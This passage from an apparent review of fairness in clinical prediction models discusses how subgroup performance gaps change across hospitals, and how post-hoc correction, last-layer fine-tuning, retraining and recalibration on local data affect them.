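*Equalized odds* is a fairness criterion that compares the groups' error rates separately for each true label. Under this framework, the gap in equalized odds stays the same after a shift if the distribution of inputs within each combination of label and attribute does not change, as in a basic subpopulation shift.

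The real cases did not satisfy this condition. A model trained on 12,024 skin cases from two American states had a largest accuracy gap between age groups of 1.05 points on cases from those states, but 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The tests showed direct effects of the site on every variable examined. The Colombian patients were older, three conditions differed in frequency even after adjustment for age and sex, and the images differed even among patients with the same condition, age and sex. For example, among older women with one type of benign growth, a typical case had three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian data. Schrouff and colleagues warn that such tests can miss changes when samples are small, so finding no difference does not prove that a variable is stable.

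Their second case directly tests a post-hoc correction. They trained a model to predict stays of more than three days in the general intensive-care units of a Boston hospital, then applied it to the hospital's cardiac units. Accuracy differed between age groups by up to about seven points in both settings. After training, they adjusted the model's predictions to equalize error rates across age groups in the general units.

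| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Largest accuracy gap, general units | 7% | 0.8% |
| Largest accuracy gap, cardiac units | about 7% | 11.4% |
| Equalized-odds gap, cardiac units | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The original results suggest how the correction could make disparities worse in the cardiac units. Accuracy for patients aged 45–64 was relatively low in the general units but relatively high in the cardiac units. An adjustment that helps this group in the general units can therefore widen its lead in the cardiac units. This is only one model and one correction, but it shows that a correction can work almost perfectly on the original data and still make results worse in a different type of unit.

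Correcting the last layer did better in a comparison on skin images. In *SWiFT*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on 45,489 images to distinguish melanoma from other lesions. They used held-out images from the original collection to correct the model in several ways, including fine-tuning only the last layer, and tested each correction on four datasets from other sources. The table gives the results for last-layer fine-tuning, with the gap measured by equalized odds.

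| Outside dataset | Attribute | AUROC, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k | Skin tone | 0.586 → 0.571 | 0.159 → 0.113 |
| DDI | Skin tone | 0.601 → 0.590 | 0.113 → 0.088 |
| Atlas | Sex | 0.788 → 0.774 | 0.031 → 0.024 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | Sex | 0.717 → 0.701 | 0.036 → 0.031 |

On all four datasets, the gap shrank and the AUROC fell slightly. Only the first reduction is clearly larger than the variation between runs. On the two datasets with skin-tone labels, the AUROC was also not far above the 0.5 of random guessing, and a model that barely distinguishes the classes has little value even if its errors are equal across subgroups.

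The method that Yan and colleagues propose also adjusts the feature extractor. It makes the largest changes to weights that contribute to the gap and the smallest to weights that matter for the diagnosis. For skin tone, it used a balanced set of about 3,600 images. On Fitzpatrick-17k, it reached an AUROC of 0.668 and a gap of 0.096, both better than with last-layer fine-tuning. The frozen features seem to have limited how much last-layer fine-tuning could help on that dataset.

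### When a good model performs unequally

A performance gap between groups at a new hospital may not come from a flaw in the model. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examine how the best possible model would perform on different groups. They assume unlimited, representative data, so neither poor fitting nor missing patients can explain a difference.

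Even this model can perform unequally, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a test sorts patients into low-risk, with a 10% risk of a complication, and high-risk, with a 40% risk, and these risks are the same in groups A and B. The most accurate rule predicts "no complication" for everyone, so it is right for 90% of low-risk patients and 60% of high-risk patients. If 80% of group A but only 20% of group B are low-risk, accuracy is 84% in A and 66% in B. No other rule based on the same test would be more accurate for B. Equal accuracy would require a more informative test for high-risk patients, or deliberately worse predictions for A.

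Pfohl and colleagues work through several ways in which groups can differ:

- In a *covariate shift*, the groups have different inputs, but the same input implies the same risk in both, as in the example. Differences in the inputs fully explain the gap.
- In a *label shift*, the outcome is more common in one group, but patients with the same outcome look alike. If the model does not use group membership, its error rates for each true label are equal, and the difference in how common the outcome is explains the rest.
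- In a *presentation shift*, the outcome is equally common but looks different in the two groups. Neither the inputs nor the labels alone explain the gap, and a model that knows the patient's group can usually predict better.

In none of these cases does optimal prediction guarantee equal performance. To find out how much of a gap a variable $V$ explains, they reweight the whole population to match the distribution of $V$ in group $a$, and compare the reweighted performance $M_a$ with the group's own:

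$$T_a = \mathbb{E}\big[m \mid A = a\big] - M_a, \qquad \text{with weights proportional to } P(A = a \mid V)$$

$m$ is the performance measure, such as accuracy. In the example, $V$ is the type of patient, and the reweighted population is 20% low-risk and 80% high-risk. Accuracy on this population is 66%, the same as on group B, so $T_B$ is zero and the mix of patients explains the whole difference.

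In American census data, differences in people's recorded characteristics accounted for much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income. These differences did not generally account for the gap in predicting enrolment in public health insurance, where adding group membership to the inputs also improved predictions for nearly all groups.

Under covariate shift, even a very poor model gets a value of zero if it does not use group membership, because its predictions are equally bad for similar patients in both groups. The test is also less reliable when the inputs reveal the group. Sex is almost perfectly predictable from Rad-DINO's features, so hardly any male and female X-rays are similar enough to compare. The test would then attribute any gap to the inputs, even if the disease looks different in women.

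The same 3.2-point gap in X-ray models at outside hospitals could reflect more hard cases among female patients, a different presentation of disease, or inconsistent labels. Retraining on local data could help if the disease presents differently, but harder cases call for better measurements, and inconsistent labels call for better labeling.

### Retraining and recalibrating on local data

Retraining at the new site removes the need to guess how the groups will change. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that predicts which surgical patients will still be taking opioids three to six months later. Its developers used data from 41,929 patients at Stanford. The researchers tested it on 397,150 Veterans Health Administration patients, among whom prolonged use was more than twice as common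 (34.3% against 14.7%).

The model's AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.70 when the model was applied to veterans. After it was retrained on 80% of them, about 318,000 people, its AUROC on the rest was 0.82. The model is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, so retraining it resembles refitting the last layer of a neural network, with recorded clinical variables in place of the network's features.

Before retraining, the AUROC was 0.68 for patients who had not taken opioids in the year before surgery and 0.63 for those who had. Retraining raised it in most groups, but a difference remained between these two, and also between patients with mild comorbidities and those with more serious ones. We would expect part of this from the causal analysis. Earlier opioid use raises the risk of later use, so knowing about it helps a model rank patients in the whole population, but not within a group whose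 members have all used opioids.

A finding about clinical benefit needs the same caution. Naderalvojoud and colleagues report that in the opioid-exposed group, treating everyone stops being worthwhile at a risk threshold of about 0.5 among veterans, compared with about 0.2 at Stanford. This threshold equals the share of patients who have the outcome, by the definition of net benefit, so the difference mainly reflects how common prolonged use was. The calibration errors are better evidence of a real fault. The original model's probabilities for opioid-exposed veterans were too low over much of its range. The researchers suggest, but did not test, training separate models for exposed and unexposed patients.

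Few hospitals have 318,000 suitable patients, and even a much smaller correction can require more data than a hospital has. *Platt scaling*, a common recalibration method, fits only two numbers, one that shifts the model's log-odds and one that scales them. It keeps patients in the same order, so it can correct probabilities but not rankings. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) examines a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days and is in use at one urban and two mainly rural hospitals in Tennessee. The table compares the number of patients each hospital had with the number a published guideline requires for recalibration.

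| Hospital | Patients required | Patients available |
|---|---|---|
| Urban academic centre | 14,224 | 42,303 |
| First satellite hospital | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Second satellite hospital | 15,299 | 905 |

These numbers are far larger than the few hundred images that suffice for DFR on Waterbirds. A readmission model has to give accurate probabilities for an outcome that the data predict only weakly, whereas a bird classifier only has to assign each image to the right class, which is nearly certain once the bird is visible.

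Recalibrating on the available patients brought calibration at the two satellite hospitals closer to ideal on average, but the results varied more from year to year. Combining data from all three hospitals changed almost nothing, because the urban centre supplied 88% to 97% of the patients and the fit mostly described them. Duplicating existing patient records to reach the required number worked at the first satellite but failed at the second, where Brown and colleagues suspect the correction overfitted. In a separate simulation with intensive-care data, artificial patients generated by neural networks improved calibration most.

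The sample size requirements apply to a hospital's patients as a whole, and reliable predictions for each subgroup can require more patients. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* shows how to check in advance whether the usual minimum is enough for the subgroups of interest. In a breast cancer example with 920 participants, from a companion paper of the same title, the expected average error in a woman's estimated risk is 0.032 before menopause and 0.027 after it, because only 26% of the participants are premenopausal. That difference is modest, but a subgroup that makes up 5% of the second satellite's 905 patients would have only about 45 members.

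A small hospital could borrow data from places that resemble it, but it is unclear which places do. *Against reflexive recalibration* notes that researchers have not agreed on how local a local correction should be, and that patients in London may differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris. Borrowed data can also help one group at the expense of another. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), adding records of elective admissions to a model of mortality among urgent admissions notably improved overall accuracy. Accuracy rose for groups including Asian and white patients, but fell for Hispanic patients by more than it rose for any other group. Existing strategies for balancing the data did not explain the differences between groups.

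Combining data from different hospitals has worked for some tasks. In *From prediction to practice*, Watson, Chambers and colleagues (2024) predicted liver and kidney problems during chemotherapy with models trained at two British hospitals. On a score that penalizes missed cases most, their liver model reached 0.78 on new patients and 0.74 on patients with lung or ovarian cancer, neither of which was in the training data. The inputs include each patient's blood tests from the two previous treatment cycles, and the relation between those tests and the next result may well vary less between hospitals and cancers than the appearance of an X-ray does. Checking subgroups was harder. The researchers left out any group with fewer than ten patients, and merging small ethnic groups into broader ones for training had unintended effects on the model's bias.
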